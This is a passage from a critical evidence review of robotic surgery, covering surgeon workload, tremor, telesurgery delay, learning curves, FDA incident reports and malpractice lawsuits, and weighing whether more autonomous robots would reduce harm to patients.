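Shugaba and colleagues report a significantly lower cognitive load with the robot in seven of their ten studies. All ten were observational, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. The count of seven is also generous:

- One of the seven measured skin conductance and just missed significance (p = 0.056).
- In another, in which surgeons operated on animals, heart measures favoured the robot but the questionnaire showed no difference.
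- In a third, which covered 170 operations on patients, the load was lower with the robot overall, yet surgeons with less than seven years in practice reported more mental demand at the end of robotic operations.

The setting also matters. Seven of the ten studies used simulators or animals. Of the three with patients, one found a lower load and two found no difference. The reviewers conclude that the limited data from real operations suggest no difference. *The Effect of a Physical and Psychological Warm Up on the Demands* compares this review with one by Park and colleagues, which covered 30 studies and reached no firm conclusion about mental load.

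Moore and colleagues tested 32 surgeons on a da Vinci Si and in a laparoscopic training box. The surgeons had done an average of 384 laparoscopic procedures and fewer than 8 robotic ones. They had one minute to familiarise themselves with each system before moving six foam balls into a cup and threading a rope through seven metal hoops.

| Measure | Robot | Laparoscopy | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
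| Total workload, balls | 70 | 91 | Yes |
| Total workload, rope | 93 | 121 | Yes |
| Mental demand, balls | 14.8 | 18.5 | No |
| Mental demand, rope | 22.3 | 26.6 | No |
| Balls dropped or knocked off, of six | 0.53 | 1.14 | Yes |
| Seconds, balls | 36 | 34 | No |
| Seconds, rope | 73 | 100 | Yes |

Most of the workload difference came from lower stress in the ball task and from lower physical demand and complexity in the rope task. On a separate scale, surgeons reported less mental effort with the robot on both tasks. Heart measurements showed no significant difference on either task, although the abstract states that they also showed less effort with the robot. The team lost the heart data from 12 surgeons because of poor signals.

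The surgeons also had a three-dimensional view when using the robot but saw the training box through a webcam on a flat screen, so the difference in view may explain some of the robot's advantage. While moving the balls, they fixed their eyes on a new point about 65 times a minute with the robot and 26 times without it. This was unexpected, because frequent switching is typical of novices in laparoscopy. The team suggests that the robot made the tasks too easy to need an expert's steady gaze. Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci, paid for the research but had no part in its design or analysis.

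Four recent sources report load measured during whole operations, most of them on patients, so we can see which part of the load changes. *RoLaCaRT-1* is a pilot trial that randomly assigned patients with right colon cancer to robotic or laparoscopic surgery. *Minimally invasive Distal Pancreatectomy eRgonOMic analysis* is an observational study of operations to remove the left part of the pancreas. *Short-term outcomes of robotic versus laparoscopic TAPP for inguinal hernia repair* pools two studies of groin hernia repair. Cook's (2026) review, *Redefining surgical ergonomics*, combines three urology studies, including one in which surgeons operated on animals.

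| Source | Operations | Overall load, robot against laparoscopy | Mental demand with the robot | Physical demand with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RoLaCaRT-1* | 27, randomised | 31 against 47, not significant | No different | Lower |
| *Minimally invasive Distal Pancreatectomy eRgonOMic analysis* | Pancreas, not randomised | 35.3 against 50.7, significant | Lower | Lower |
| *Short-term outcomes of robotic versus laparoscopic TAPP for inguinal hernia repair* | 966, two studies | No significant difference | No significant difference | Lower |
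| Cook | Three urology studies | Lower, not significant | Higher | Lower |

Physical workload was lower with the robot in every row of the table, and the results for mental workload were mixed. Only the pancreas operations showed clearly lower mental workload with the robot, but those patients were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

Cook's pooled figure deserves little weight. The reported difference of 5.29 standard deviations is not believable for questionnaire scores, and one of the three studies followed a single surgeon. In the largest study, on kidney removal from living donors, the overall score was highest with the robot, at 73.9, against 65.3 for laparoscopy and 72.1 for open surgery. Cook also advises caution about the finding of higher mental demand, because most earlier research contradicts it.

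*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) cites average NASA-TLX scores of 32.4 with the robot and 45.6 for laparoscopy as evidence that robots reduce cognitive strain. The figures come from an earlier study, and the paper gives neither the number of surgeons nor the kind of operation. The 13-point gap is plausible, since it is close to those in the colon and pancreas operations. But it is weak evidence about cognitive strain, because the overall score also includes physical strain.

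### What brain recordings add

The year after their review, much of the same team reported the opposite result from live surgery. Shugaba, Subar and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical Stress*, fitted 13 surgeons with an eight-electrode cap and recorded them during 54 operations on the bowel, kidney or womb. The surgeons' shoulder, neck and back muscles worked harder in laparoscopy than with the robot. Their alpha power was lower with the robot, which the team interprets as a sign of greater demand on attention.

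Seven of the surgeons did all the laparoscopic operations and the other six did all the robotic ones, and the laparoscopic surgeons had significantly more experience. This makes it hard to tell whether any difference in results came from the equipment or from differences between the two small groups of surgeons.

The recordings weakly suggest that differences between the surgeons explain some of the gap between the groups. The team measured each surgeon just before the operation and at three points during it. Alpha power fell in both groups once they started, and the gap between the groups did not change significantly. If the console caused the extra demand, the gap should have been small beforehand and widened during the operation. Theta power was also lower with the robot, although theta often rises with mental effort. The Intuitive Foundation funded both this study and the earlier review,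 so its funding did not guarantee a favourable result.

### How heavy the load is at a console

Comparisons don't show how demanding console work is in absolute terms, but Zamudio and colleagues come closer. They gave SURG-TLX to the staff after 90 da Vinci operations at three American hospitals and collected 188 questionnaires, 52 of them from surgeons. The average score was 32.7 out of 120. Surgeons' average scores ranged from 25.0 in weight-loss surgery to 45.1 in urology, where operations averaged more than four and a half hours and included removing the prostate or part of a kidney. In general surgery, which was mostly hernia repairs, the surgeons' average was 27.4.

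About a fifth of the staff scored above 50, including 14 of the 52 surgeons. Zamudio and colleagues use 50 because earlier research suggests that physicians' performance begins to fall at about that level. The threshold probably comes from questionnaires scored out of 100. If so, it is too low for a sum that can reach 120, and a fifth overestimates the share of staff whose workload was high enough to affect their performance.

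These results support claim 1 with two qualifications. The load is substantial in long, intricate operations but modest in routine ones, and it doesn't fall on the surgeon alone. Workload scores averaged 34.9 for surgeons, 33.8 for surgical technicians, 32.2 for nurses and 28.1 for anaesthesia staff, and the differences were not significant. Task complexity was the only aspect of workload that surgeons rated significantly higher than nurses and technicians did. A machine that relieved the surgeon at the console might leave much of the team's load in place, or move some of it to the bedside.

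### Novices and experts

Experience affects how the two systems compare, but not in a consistent direction. In one of the experiments that Shugaba and colleagues reviewed, novices and laparoscopic experts felt more time pressure with handheld instruments, while robotic experts felt the same time pressure with either. In another, young surgeons found robotic operations more mentally demanding by the end, while the surgeon who had done the most operations in the study reported significantly less mental fatigue after using the robot. Moore and colleagues found that surgeons who had done more robotic procedures performed better on the robot, but laparoscopic experience made no difference to performance on either system.

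Practice with a particular machine seems to matter more than seniority. When surgeons know one system well and the other hardly at all, comparing the two systems partly measures familiarity. Studies of beginners may overstate the workload of operators who have learned the system.

### Does less load mean fewer errors?

The surgeons in Moore's experiment reported less workload with the robot and dropped half as many balls. Wristed instruments and a three-dimensional view could have produced both results, so the experiment doesn't show that the lower workload prevented the errors.

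In other studies, lower workload did not come with better performance. *Robotic intracorporeal anastomosis enhances technical precision while reducing surgeon cognitive load* is a 2026 study of surgical joins made inside the body. In first-time operations, surgeons rated their overall load at 13.1 with the robot and 26.0 without it, but their objectively measured performance was almost identical, at 4.69 and 4.61. In an experiment that Shugaba and colleagues reviewed, 117 surgeons at a conference practised stitching both ways. Most scored higher with laparoscopy but found it physically harder and preferred the robot.

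The relationship between workload and error may even reverse with skill. Roberts and colleagues found that novices made more errors as their workload rose, while experienced surgeons made fewer. One explanation is that experts do routine steps almost automatically, so their workload rises when they are concentrating on a hard step. A machine that lowered their workload at that moment would not necessarily help them. Questionnaire scores for workload therefore can't replace error counts, and an argument for automation based on workload alone is incomplete.

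### Tremor and precision

Some of the operator's limits are physical. A hand trembles about 8 to 12 times a second, and during retinal surgery the tremor measures 100 to 200 micrometres from peak to peak, about the width of a retinal vein.

Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion*, compared how people move an instrument by hand and through a robot. Earlier comparisons had changed the tool along with the controls, because a robot's wristed instrument differs from a handheld one. In this study, the robot held the same instrument that participants used by hand, inserted through the same port in the same model eye. Three retinal surgeons, six trainee eye doctors and seven novices touched five targets on a simulated retina, both by hand and through a pen-shaped controller that scaled rotations down by 3 to 1.

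| Median in the fourth trial | By hand | Through the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 37 s | 111 s |
| Speed of the tip | 1.2 mm/s | 0.3 mm/s |
| Separate movements | 16.5 | 58 |
| Range of angles covered | 31° | 12° |

In these trials everyone reached all five targets with both methods, without injuring the retina. However, five targets out of a possible twelve is an easy standard, so the result doesn't show that the two methods are equally precise.

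Most of the delay came from the robot, which could turn the instrument at no more than 1.5 degrees per second, whereas people reached 14.4 by hand. The robot's path was 0.79 times as long as the manual path and its average speed was 0.25 times as high, which predicts a trial about 3.2 times as long, close to the 3.0 the team observed. Participants were still getting faster when the experiment ended, by about 27 seconds per trial.

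Geometry and motion scaling account for essentially all of the reduction in tremor, because the controller sent its position unfiltered. The handle trembled by about 23 micrometres at the grip, which is 100 mm from its pivot. The instrument's tip is only about 20 mm from its own pivot in the wall of the eye, so the same rotation moves it a fifth as far, and the 3 to 1 scaling divides that by three. This leaves about 1.5 micrometres of tremor at the tip, compared with 38 in unassisted surgery. The 1.5 micrometre figure is calculated, because the simulator did not record the tip often enough to measure tremor.

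A steady tip can still be inaccurate, because the robot does not correct pointing errors smaller than 0.1 degrees. At a depth of 20 mm, an error of that size puts the tip about 35 micrometres off target, which is roughly the size of the tremor that the system removes.

The operator's hand did not become steadier with the robot. Sensor gloves recorded about twice as much finger activity and three times as much variation in the pinch. Participants pressed and released the aiming button a median of 29 times per trial, although the task required only five to ten presses. The team always ran the glove trial last, so tiredness may explain some of the difference. Even so, a system that protects the eye from tremor can increase the work of the operator's hand.

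### Missing touch

Keenan and colleagues argue that judging force by eye, as surgeons still do on most consoles, raises the risk of injuring a vessel or organ, especially for surgeons who are still learning. They name the da Vinci 5 as the only robot with force feedback, although the Senhance, a rival system in clinical use since 2017, also has it. Cook mentions that without feedback, surgeons may also grip the controls too hard, which could explain sore wrists and fingers.

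Moore, Zamudio, Shugaba and their colleagues all studied older da Vinci models without force feedback, so their results may overstate the workload on a current console that has it. Feeling the tissue removes some guesswork, but it also gives the surgeon another signal to interpret, and only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

In the chest operations with the da Vinci 5, surgeons chose their own feedback settings, so those who turned the feedback up and used less force may already have been gentler. Tearing also depends more on peak force than on average force. A better test would randomly switch feedback on and off for each surgeon and record peak force and tissue damage.

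### Delay and remote surgery

When the surgeon sits far from the patient, commands take time to reach the robot and the picture takes time to come back. If the surgeon is moving the instrument at 20 mm per second and the total delay is 150 milliseconds, the surgeon has commanded another 3 mm by the time a movement appears on the screen. With a delay of 500 milliseconds, the distance is 10 mm. People compensate by slowing down, or by moving a little and waiting for the picture to catch up.

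Distance accounts for only part of the delay. Light in glass fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip to a patient 1,000 km away takes about 10 milliseconds. Much of the remaining delay comes from compressing and decoding the video and routing the data. Marescaux, Leroy and colleagues (2001) reported in *Transatlantic robot-assisted telesurgery* that the total delay averaged about 155 milliseconds when surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg in 2001. The humanoid robot used in the pig operations had about the same delay in bench tests, which involved no transatlantic link.

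Xu, Perez and colleagues (2014), in *Determination of the latency effects on surgical performance*, looked for the delay at which performance falls. Sixteen medical students did two exercises on a robotic simulator while the software imposed delays of 0 to 1,000 milliseconds in random order. The students were not told the length of each delay.

| Delay | Effect on the operator |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 ms | Mild; the team calls this range ideal |
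| 300 ms | Still suitable |
| 400–500 ms | Perhaps acceptable, but tiring |
| 600–700 ms | Hard; only for simple, low-risk procedures |
| 800–1,000 ms | Very hard; the team advises against operating |

Completion time and errors rose gradually with delay, so no sharp threshold separates safe delays from unsafe ones. The participants were students on a simulator, and the delay bands are based partly on their own ratings. Experienced surgeons might tolerate longer delays or notice shorter ones.

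Trials with patients have begun to compare remote with local surgery. In one, which the *BMJ* published in January 2026, surgeons at five Chinese hospitals operated on 72 patients with prostate or kidney tumours, half of them remotely. Remote operations were no less likely to succeed than local ones, within a margin the team had set in advance. The trial was too small to provide much information about rare failures. Even if the connection never fails in 36 remote operations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%.

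Kelly (2026), in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*, describes device makers already preparing for surgeons to operate on patients hundreds of miles away. One of them, XCath, has a robot for working inside blood vessels, where Yang, Kang and colleagues want to automate steering.

Delay gives automation a technical advantage that doesn't depend on the operator's skill. A robot that places a stitch by itself at the bedside doesn't have to wait for video to travel a long distance, but its remote supervisor still does. If the total delay is 300 milliseconds and the robot moves at 20 mm per second, the instrument travels 6 mm after a mistake before a stop command can reach it, even if the supervisor reacts instantly.

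## Records from practice: surgeon skill, learning curves, incident reports and lawsuits

Claim 2 is that operators' limits cause a material share of the harm that patients suffer. Simulator exercises can't test this because they involve no patients, so the evidence has to come from records of real operations. Surgeons, manufacturers, regulators and courts all keep such records. The records differ on how often the surgeon is at fault, largely because each group writes them for different reasons.

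### Rating surgeons from video

The best-known evidence that skill matters to patients comes from outside robotics. In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues asked 20 surgeons in Michigan to each submit one video of a laparoscopic gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation that reroutes the gut. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know whose operation they were watching, rated each video from 1 to 5, and the average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The team compared these ratings with the risk-adjusted outcomes of 10,343 patients.

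| Outcome | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Second operation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmission to hospital | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Death | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

If skill explained the whole gap, the highest-rated surgeons would have avoided about 64% of the complications among the lowest-rated surgeons' patients (9.3 of every 14.5). A share that large would support claim 2, but surgeons with higher-rated videos may also have had more practice, better teams or better hospitals.

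A later comparison makes the hospital explanation less likely and narrows the finding. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* used the bypass skill ratings of 20 surgeons, apparently the same group, to predict complications after sleeve gastrectomy, which removes most of the stomach. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top quarter of surgeons, 6.4% for the middle half and 5.5% for the bottom quarter. The top-rated surgeons' sleeve patients did no better, even though these surgeons were still faster and did more than twice as many weight-loss operations a year. One explanation is that a bypass requires the surgeon to join the stomach to the bowel and a sleeve doesn't, so differences in skill show up only in the harder operation. If so, this would favour the plan by Yang, Kang and colleagues to automate the hardest subtasks first.

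Other researchers have counted errors directly. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes a study of 175 unedited videos of rectal operations, in which patients with more recorded errors had more early complications. It also describes 61 keyhole stomach operations, in which a low skill rating was associated with 6.5 times the odds of a major complication (margin of error 1.6 to 26). Error counts bear more directly on claim 2 than ratings of a surgeon's general ability, because they link particular actions to particular patients.

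For robotic surgery the results are mixed. Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024), in *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, studied operations that remove a tumour and leave the rest of the kidney. Other surgeons scored video clips from 1 to 5, and the team compared ten surgeons' scores with the results of their patients. For each extra point in a surgeon's score:

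- the share of patients with cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue, called a positive margin, was 8.2 percentage points lower;
- readmissions within 30 days were 5.7 points lower;
- hospital stays longer than three days were 6.8 points lower;
- the share of patients whose kidney went without blood for more than 30 minutes was 9.4 points higher.

The last result is the opposite of what would be expected, because more skilled surgeons clamped for longer. Wang and colleagues suggest that better surgeons receive harder cases, which need longer clamping. They adjusted for tumour size and position, so if referral still reversed this result, it could have distorted the others too. The surgeons were volunteers who chose their own videos, and none scored below 3.5. The reported margins of error look too narrow for ten surgeons, possibly because the calculation treated patients of the same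 surgeon as independent.

*Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes* (Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues, 2026) found no link between skill and complications in 164 robotic operations on the oesophagus, stomach, liver and pancreas. At least two trained surgeons scored each video on GEARS, a standard 5-to-25 scale for robotic skill. About half the patients had a complication. Each extra GEARS point was associated with 22% higher odds of a complication, but the margin of error ran from 19% lower to 84% higher, so a useful benefit from skill remains possible.

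The scores also varied very little, averaging 19.9 with a standard deviation of 0.86, which makes an effect of skill hard to detect. The statistical model also adjusted for the length of the operation, and each extra hour was associated with about 52% higher odds of a complication. Lower-rated operations took longer. If less skilled surgeons harm patients partly by operating for longer, adjusting for time hides that part of the effect. But long operations may simply be the difficult ones.

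### What the robot's motion data reveal

Researchers can also assess skill without video review, using the hand movements that a console robot measures. They usually report how well software separates experts from non-experts as an area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the software ranks a randomly chosen expert's operation above a randomly chosen non-expert's. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

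Ueki, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery*, recorded 98 prostate removals by 16 surgeons on the Hinotori, a Japanese console robot, and analysed the step in which the surgeon joins the bladder to the urethra. This step took certified instructors an average of 45 minutes and the other surgeons 68 minutes, even though the other surgeons had an average of 22 years' experience.

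Software that used 25 measures of movement and time reached an AUC of 0.89 when tested on new operations by surgeons whose other operations it had already analysed. On surgeons new to the software, the AUC fell to 0.57, barely better than guessing, because the software had partly learned to recognise individual surgeons. A simpler version did better, at 0.79 to 0.84, using three measures: how often the left hand's speed peaked, how much the right hand's speed varied, and how long the step took.

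Patients' results differed much less than the surgeons' movements. Urine leaked from the new join in 4 of the instructors' 68 patients and 1 of the other surgeons' 30. Three months after surgery, 46% of the instructors' patients and 23% of the others' no longer needed pads, a difference just short of statistical significance. By six months the figures were 58% and 53%. Ueki and colleagues found larger differences in the surgeons' movements between patients with and without leaks, but only five patients had leaks.

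STITCHES's *Robot motion data predicts surgeon experience* (2026) describes a study in *Annals of Surgery* in which Ballo and colleagues analysed recordings of 234 robotic gallbladder dissections. Motion data separated senior surgeons from trainees with a score of 0.97 out of 1. Motion data and clinical details each scored 0.72 in predicting outcomes, and the two together scored 0.75. Much of what distinguishes an expert's movements seems to make little difference to how a gallbladder patient fares. The 0.72 also partly reflects the patient's condition, because scarred or inflamed tissue slows down any surgeon.

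Predictions of recovery after prostate surgery have been weaker. *Role of Deep Learning in Prostate Cancer Management* describes a model by Hung and colleagues that used robot motion data and clinical details from 79 patients to predict when they would regain bladder control. It scored 0.6, meaning it put about 60% of pairs of patients in the right order. Cedars-Sinai's *AI System Reads Surgical Videos to Predict Patient Recovery* announces a system that forecasts recovery as well as human experts' annotations do, which would save the experts' time but not improve the forecast.

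### How researchers draw a learning curve

A learning curve tracks a surgeon's results over consecutive operations. Researchers want to know after how many cases the surgeon has finished learning, and a common way to find out is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. They take the average operating time over the whole series, subtract it from each operation's time and keep a running total of the differences. Here is an invented series of seven operations with an average of 210 minutes:

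| Operation | Minutes | Difference from average | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | +30 | 30 |
| 2 | 230 | +20 | 50 |
| 3 | 220 | +10 | 60 |
| 4 | 210 | 0 | 60 |
| 5 | 200 | −10 | 50 |
| 6 | 190 | −20 | 30 |
| 7 | 180 | −30 | 0 |

The running total rises while the surgeon is slower than average and falls once the surgeon is faster. It peaks at operations 3 and 4, so a study might report a learning curve of three or four cases, even though the surgeon keeps getting faster until the end. If the surgeon then does seven more operations of 180 minutes each, the average drops to 195 and the peak moves to operation 5. The estimated learning curve is now longer, although the first seven operations are unchanged, because a CUSUM peak depends on how many operations the researchers include.

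Soomro, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic review of learning curves in robot‐assisted surgery*, reviewed 49 studies of robotic operations on patients and found little agreement on how to measure a learning curve. Some teams counted cases until the results levelled off, and others until surgeons matched an experienced colleague's typical time or their own results in laparoscopy. The measures included time in 42 studies. Only 17 studies gave figures for the surgeons' previous experience. Of the 41 that gave the number of robotic surgeons, 33 had fewer than five.

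Estimates of the learning period in the review ranged from none, in one study of gallbladder removal through a single cut, to more than 404 cases for heart valve repair. Soomro and colleagues also warn that a plateau shows only that the surgeon has stopped improving, which can happen at a mediocre level.

Surgeons can also get faster without any visible benefit to patients. *Assessing the learning curve of robot-assisted total mesorectal excision* followed seven Dutch surgeons through 531 robotic operations for rectal cancer. Their operating times levelled off after 12 to 35 cases, but complications and the completeness of tumour removal were no different before and after that point. Beginners may have protected their patients by working slowly, in which case their limited skill lengthened operations but caused little harm.

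### How many prostate operations it takes

Robotic prostate removal has some of the most detailed learning-curve records. The surgeon has to remove the cancer, spare the nerves needed for erections and rejoin the urethra so that the patient regains bladder control. Keenan and colleagues estimate that a surgeon needs 150 to 250 cases to become proficient, and note that some authorities put mastery at more than 800. Their figure for robotic womb removal is about 91 cases.

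The evidence for the two prostate figures is thin. The lower range comes from an expert consensus meeting and an overview of training. The figure of 800 comes from one surgeon's series of 1,552 consecutive operations. Two reviews, *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology* and *Learning Curves in Robotic Urological Oncological Surgery*, give estimates for separate outcomes.

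| What improves | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Operating time | 15 to 140 cases in the studies that found an end point | Soomro and colleagues |
| Operating time | Settles at 200 to 400 cases | *Learning Curves in Robotic Urological Oncological Surgery* |
| Blood loss | Settles at 100 to 230 cases | *Learning Curves in Robotic Urological Oncological Surgery* |
| Positive margins | 15.3% after 10 cases, 6.7% after 250 | *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology* |
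| Sexual function | Settles at 250 to 300 nerve-sparing cases | *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology* |
| Bladder control | 60% recover it at first, 90% after 400 cases | *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology* |

Surgeons get faster long before they reach their best results for patients. A surgeon with 10 previous cases leaves cancer at the edge of the removed tissue, called a positive margin, in about 15 of every 100 patients, compared with about 7 for a surgeon with 250 previous cases. This fall is some of the clearest evidence from robotic surgery for claim 2. A positive margin isn't necessarily a mistake, since some tumours have already grown to the edge of the gland. But that doesn't explain the fall unless surgeons also change which patients they accept as they gain experience.

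Previous experience doesn't reliably shorten the learning curve. *The learning curve of single‐port extraperitoneal robotic radical prostatectomy* follows a newly trained surgeon using a robot that works through one cut instead of several. Operating time and complications settled after 25 to 30 cases. In another series, a surgeon with more than ten years' experience of the standard robotic operation needed 62 cases. The two teams may have defined proficiency differently, or the experienced surgeon may have had more habits to unlearn.

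A learning curve is an argument for practice as much as for autonomy. According to Keenan and colleagues, the same consensus meeting concluded that laparoscopic experience, simulation and structured supervision could shorten the curve for selected procedures from over 150 cases to as few as 12 to 15. Autonomy would have to do better than such training, or reach patients whose surgeons will never do enough cases, such as those at small hospitals, where few surgeons do hundreds of prostate removals.

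### Incident reports to the FDA

Unlike skill studies, which compare surgeons with one another, incident reports describe individual cases in which something went wrong. In the United States, many go to MAUDE, the FDA's public database of suspected problems with medical devices. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report to it, and clinicians and patients may choose to.

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used software they had written to find and sort adverse event reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, then checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports, including 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. American surgeons did about 1.75 million robotic operations in that period. From 2007, reported injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations.

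The team read the injury and death reports from 2000 to 2012 and recorded the cause each reporter gave.

| Cause given by the reporter | Injuries (410) | Deaths (86) |
|---|---|---|
| Device malfunction | 254 (62.0%) | No separate category |
| Mistake by surgeon or staff | 29 (7.1%) | 6 (7.0%) |
| Inherent risk of surgery or the patient's history | 16 (3.9%) | 53 (61.6%) |
| Poor positioning of the patient | 17 (4.1%) | No separate category |
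| Burns near the cuts, stray current or electric shock | 17 (4.1%) | No separate category |
| None | 77 (18.8%) | 27 (31.4%) |

Operators' mistakes are the recorded cause of only a small share of harm in these figures, rising to 8.7% of injuries and 10.2% of deaths when reports that gave no cause are left out. But the figures are a poor guide to how often people err, for several reasons.

Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports. They report on devices and often don't know what the surgeon did. If a surgeon cuts the wrong duct with a working instrument, there is no device problem to report. Alemzadeh and colleagues say that reporters are less likely to submit events that don't involve the device, such as human errors.

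Many events of every kind are missing from the reports. Reported device malfunctions came to 0.46% of operations, while hospitals that published their own figures averaged 3%. Reported injuries and deaths came to 0.08% of operations, while the lowest complication rate in earlier studies of robotic surgery was 2%. Some of those complications had nothing to do with the robot, so the two rates measure different things, but the gap is wide enough that many errors could have gone unreported.

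The categories also overlap. Fifteen of the 86 patients died during the operation, five of them after an accidental cut or puncture of an organ. One reporter may call such an injury a mistake and another an inherent risk of surgery. In one report the team examined closely, an electronic component failed and the robot stopped working. The surgeon chose to operate the camera by hand instead of switching to a conventional operation. The procedure took very long, the gas that holds the abdomen or chest open leaked away, and the patient was injured. The team blamed the component, the training and possibly the surgeon's decision.

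Their list of unsafe practices includes misplaced entry cuts, wrong settings for the electric cutting tools, wrong cable connections and too little experience with emergencies. Few entries concern poor manual skill, and staff make many of the listed errors before the surgeon sits down at the console.

Alemzadeh and colleagues cite a smaller review, drawn from the same database, of 50 injuries and deaths in gynaecology from 2006 to 2012. In that review, Manoucheri and colleagues attributed 21% to operator error, 14% to system failures, and 65% to causes not directly related to the robot. The share for operator error is three times the 7% in the larger review, but 50 cases are too few to tell which figure is more accurate.

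### Reports since 2013

Later analyses cover narrower questions. Keenan and colleagues cite a study of gynaecology reports from 2010 to 2020, which attributed most malfunctions to accessories and found that the malfunctions had little effect on the operations. *Robotic stapler use* (Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna, 2021) found 31 complications of at least moderate severity since 2014 that reporters attributed to robotic staplers. The most common faults included staple lines that failed to form and staplers that broke or misfired.

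*Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* trained software on 4,568 da Vinci reports from 2013 to 2023, of which 2,084, or 46%, involved harm to a patient. In the earlier period, only about 14% of reports were of injuries or deaths. The newer set must be a small selection, since Alemzadeh and colleagues counted more than 5,000 reports in 2013 alone, so the higher percentage doesn't show that the robot has become more dangerous. One example in the newer paper describes a surgeon who misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, after which the patient died. None of these later studies gives the share of such errors across all robotic operations.

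Even the number of reports per year is misleading. Reports of broken instruments jumped in mid-2012, when the manufacturer changed its reporting practices, and public concern about robotic surgery grew in early 2013. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) quotes the FDA's warning that nobody can determine how common an event is from this database.

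### Lawsuits

Keenan and colleagues cite an earlier count by De Ravin and colleagues, who found 61 American malpractice cases over robotic surgery from 2006 to 2021 in the legal database Westlaw. Patients or their families alleged negligent surgery in 82.2% of cases, a missed or wrong diagnosis in 46.7%, delayed treatment in 35.6% and lack of informed consent in 31.1%. Most suits contained several allegations. Hysterectomy was the most common operation, at 42.2%.

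The percentages probably describe fewer than 61 cases. Each matches a whole number of cases out of 45, but 82.2% matches no whole number out of 61. The 45 are presumably the cases from 2014 to 2021, leaving 16 from the eight years before. If so, suits rose by about 180%, and the review's "more than 250%" may come from 45 being 281% of 16. Surgeons also did far more robotic operations in the later period. The annual number in the United States grew tenfold between 2006 and 2013, so the rise in lawsuits doesn't show that the operations became riskier.

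An allegation of negligence doesn't establish that the surgeon was negligent. In the later period, 77.8% of verdicts favoured the defence. If that means 35 of 45 cases, the patient's side won a verdict or settlement in no more than ten. Patients alleged negligent surgery in about 37 cases, so at least 27 of those cases ended in a defence verdict. A defence verdict means that the patient's lawyers failed to prove negligence. The surgeon may still have made an error, since even a careful surgeon can cut the wrong structure.

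When patients won, they won large sums. Damages ranged from about $10,000 to $5 million, with an average of $1.25 million. The individual cases that Keenan and colleagues describe show what the word "negligence" covers:

- A woman died of sepsis after a robotic womb removal because nobody detected a hole in her bowel. The award was $5 million.
- After another death from a missed bowel leak, the verdict divided the fault between the surgeon (40%), a staffing agency (40%) and the hospital (20%).
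- A surgical team found and repaired only one of two holes in a patient's bowel. The award was about $505,000.
- A man developed chronic pain from a crush injury caused by his position on the table during prostate surgery, and settled for $950,000.
- A robot arm moved by itself and tore a patient's liver during gallbladder removal. The case, which alleged both a malfunction and improper use, settled for $700,000.

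In the bowel cases, the most damaging failure was often that nobody noticed the injury in time. Keenan and colleagues point out that a console puts the surgeon several metres from the patient and narrows the field of view, which may delay the surgeon in recognizing bleeding or a perforation. This supports the idea that console work has its own risks, but the same injuries also go unnoticed in conventional surgery, and the cases don't show whether this happens more often with a robot.

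### Why the records disagree about who errs

Keenan and colleagues conclude that human error contributes more than device failure to the legal risk of robotic surgery, while Alemzadeh's figures suggest that devices cause most reported injuries. Both findings result largely from how cases come to be recorded.

| Record | Who writes it | What gets a case in | Share put down to people |
|---|---|---|---|
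| FDA injury reports, 2000–2012 | Mostly manufacturers | A suspected device problem | 7.1% mistakes |
| FDA gynaecology reports, 2006–2012 | Mostly manufacturers, with researchers reassessing the cause | A suspected device problem | 21% operator error |
| Malpractice suits, 2014–2021 | Patients' lawyers | Someone to blame and damages worth suing for | 82.2% alleged negligent surgery |
| Skill ratings | Other surgeons | A video, usually from a volunteer | No cause given |

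A malpractice suit has to allege that a person or hospital fell below the standard of care. Claims that the robot was defective are usually brought separately, against the manufacturer, so a search for malpractice cases will find few of them. The FDA's database has the opposite bias, toward device problems. If a robot's instrument sparks and burns the bowel, and the surgeon then misses the burn, the manufacturer may report the spark while the lawyer sues over the missed burn. Both accounts would be accurate, but a reader who saw only one would misjudge the cause.

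The FDA database had more than 1,500 reported injuries and deaths in 14 years, while the other record had 61 lawsuits in 16 years. Most injured patients don't sue, and those who do tend to have severe injuries and a case that a lawyer expects to win. So neither the 7% nor the 82% is an estimate of how often surgeons cause harm.

Skill ratings avoid some of these problems because the patients come from a registry that covers both good and bad results. But they don't identify any error. The gap between Birkmeyer's best and worst surgeons might come from dexterity, such as better stitching, but it might also come from wiser decisions about when to stop or better care on the ward.

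### Whether autonomy would have prevented the harm

Showing that a more autonomous robot would have prevented an injury requires evidence that an operator's action caused it, that the action was part of a step the robot could have performed, and that the robot would have done better on that patient. The records sometimes contain evidence of the first but almost never of the other two.

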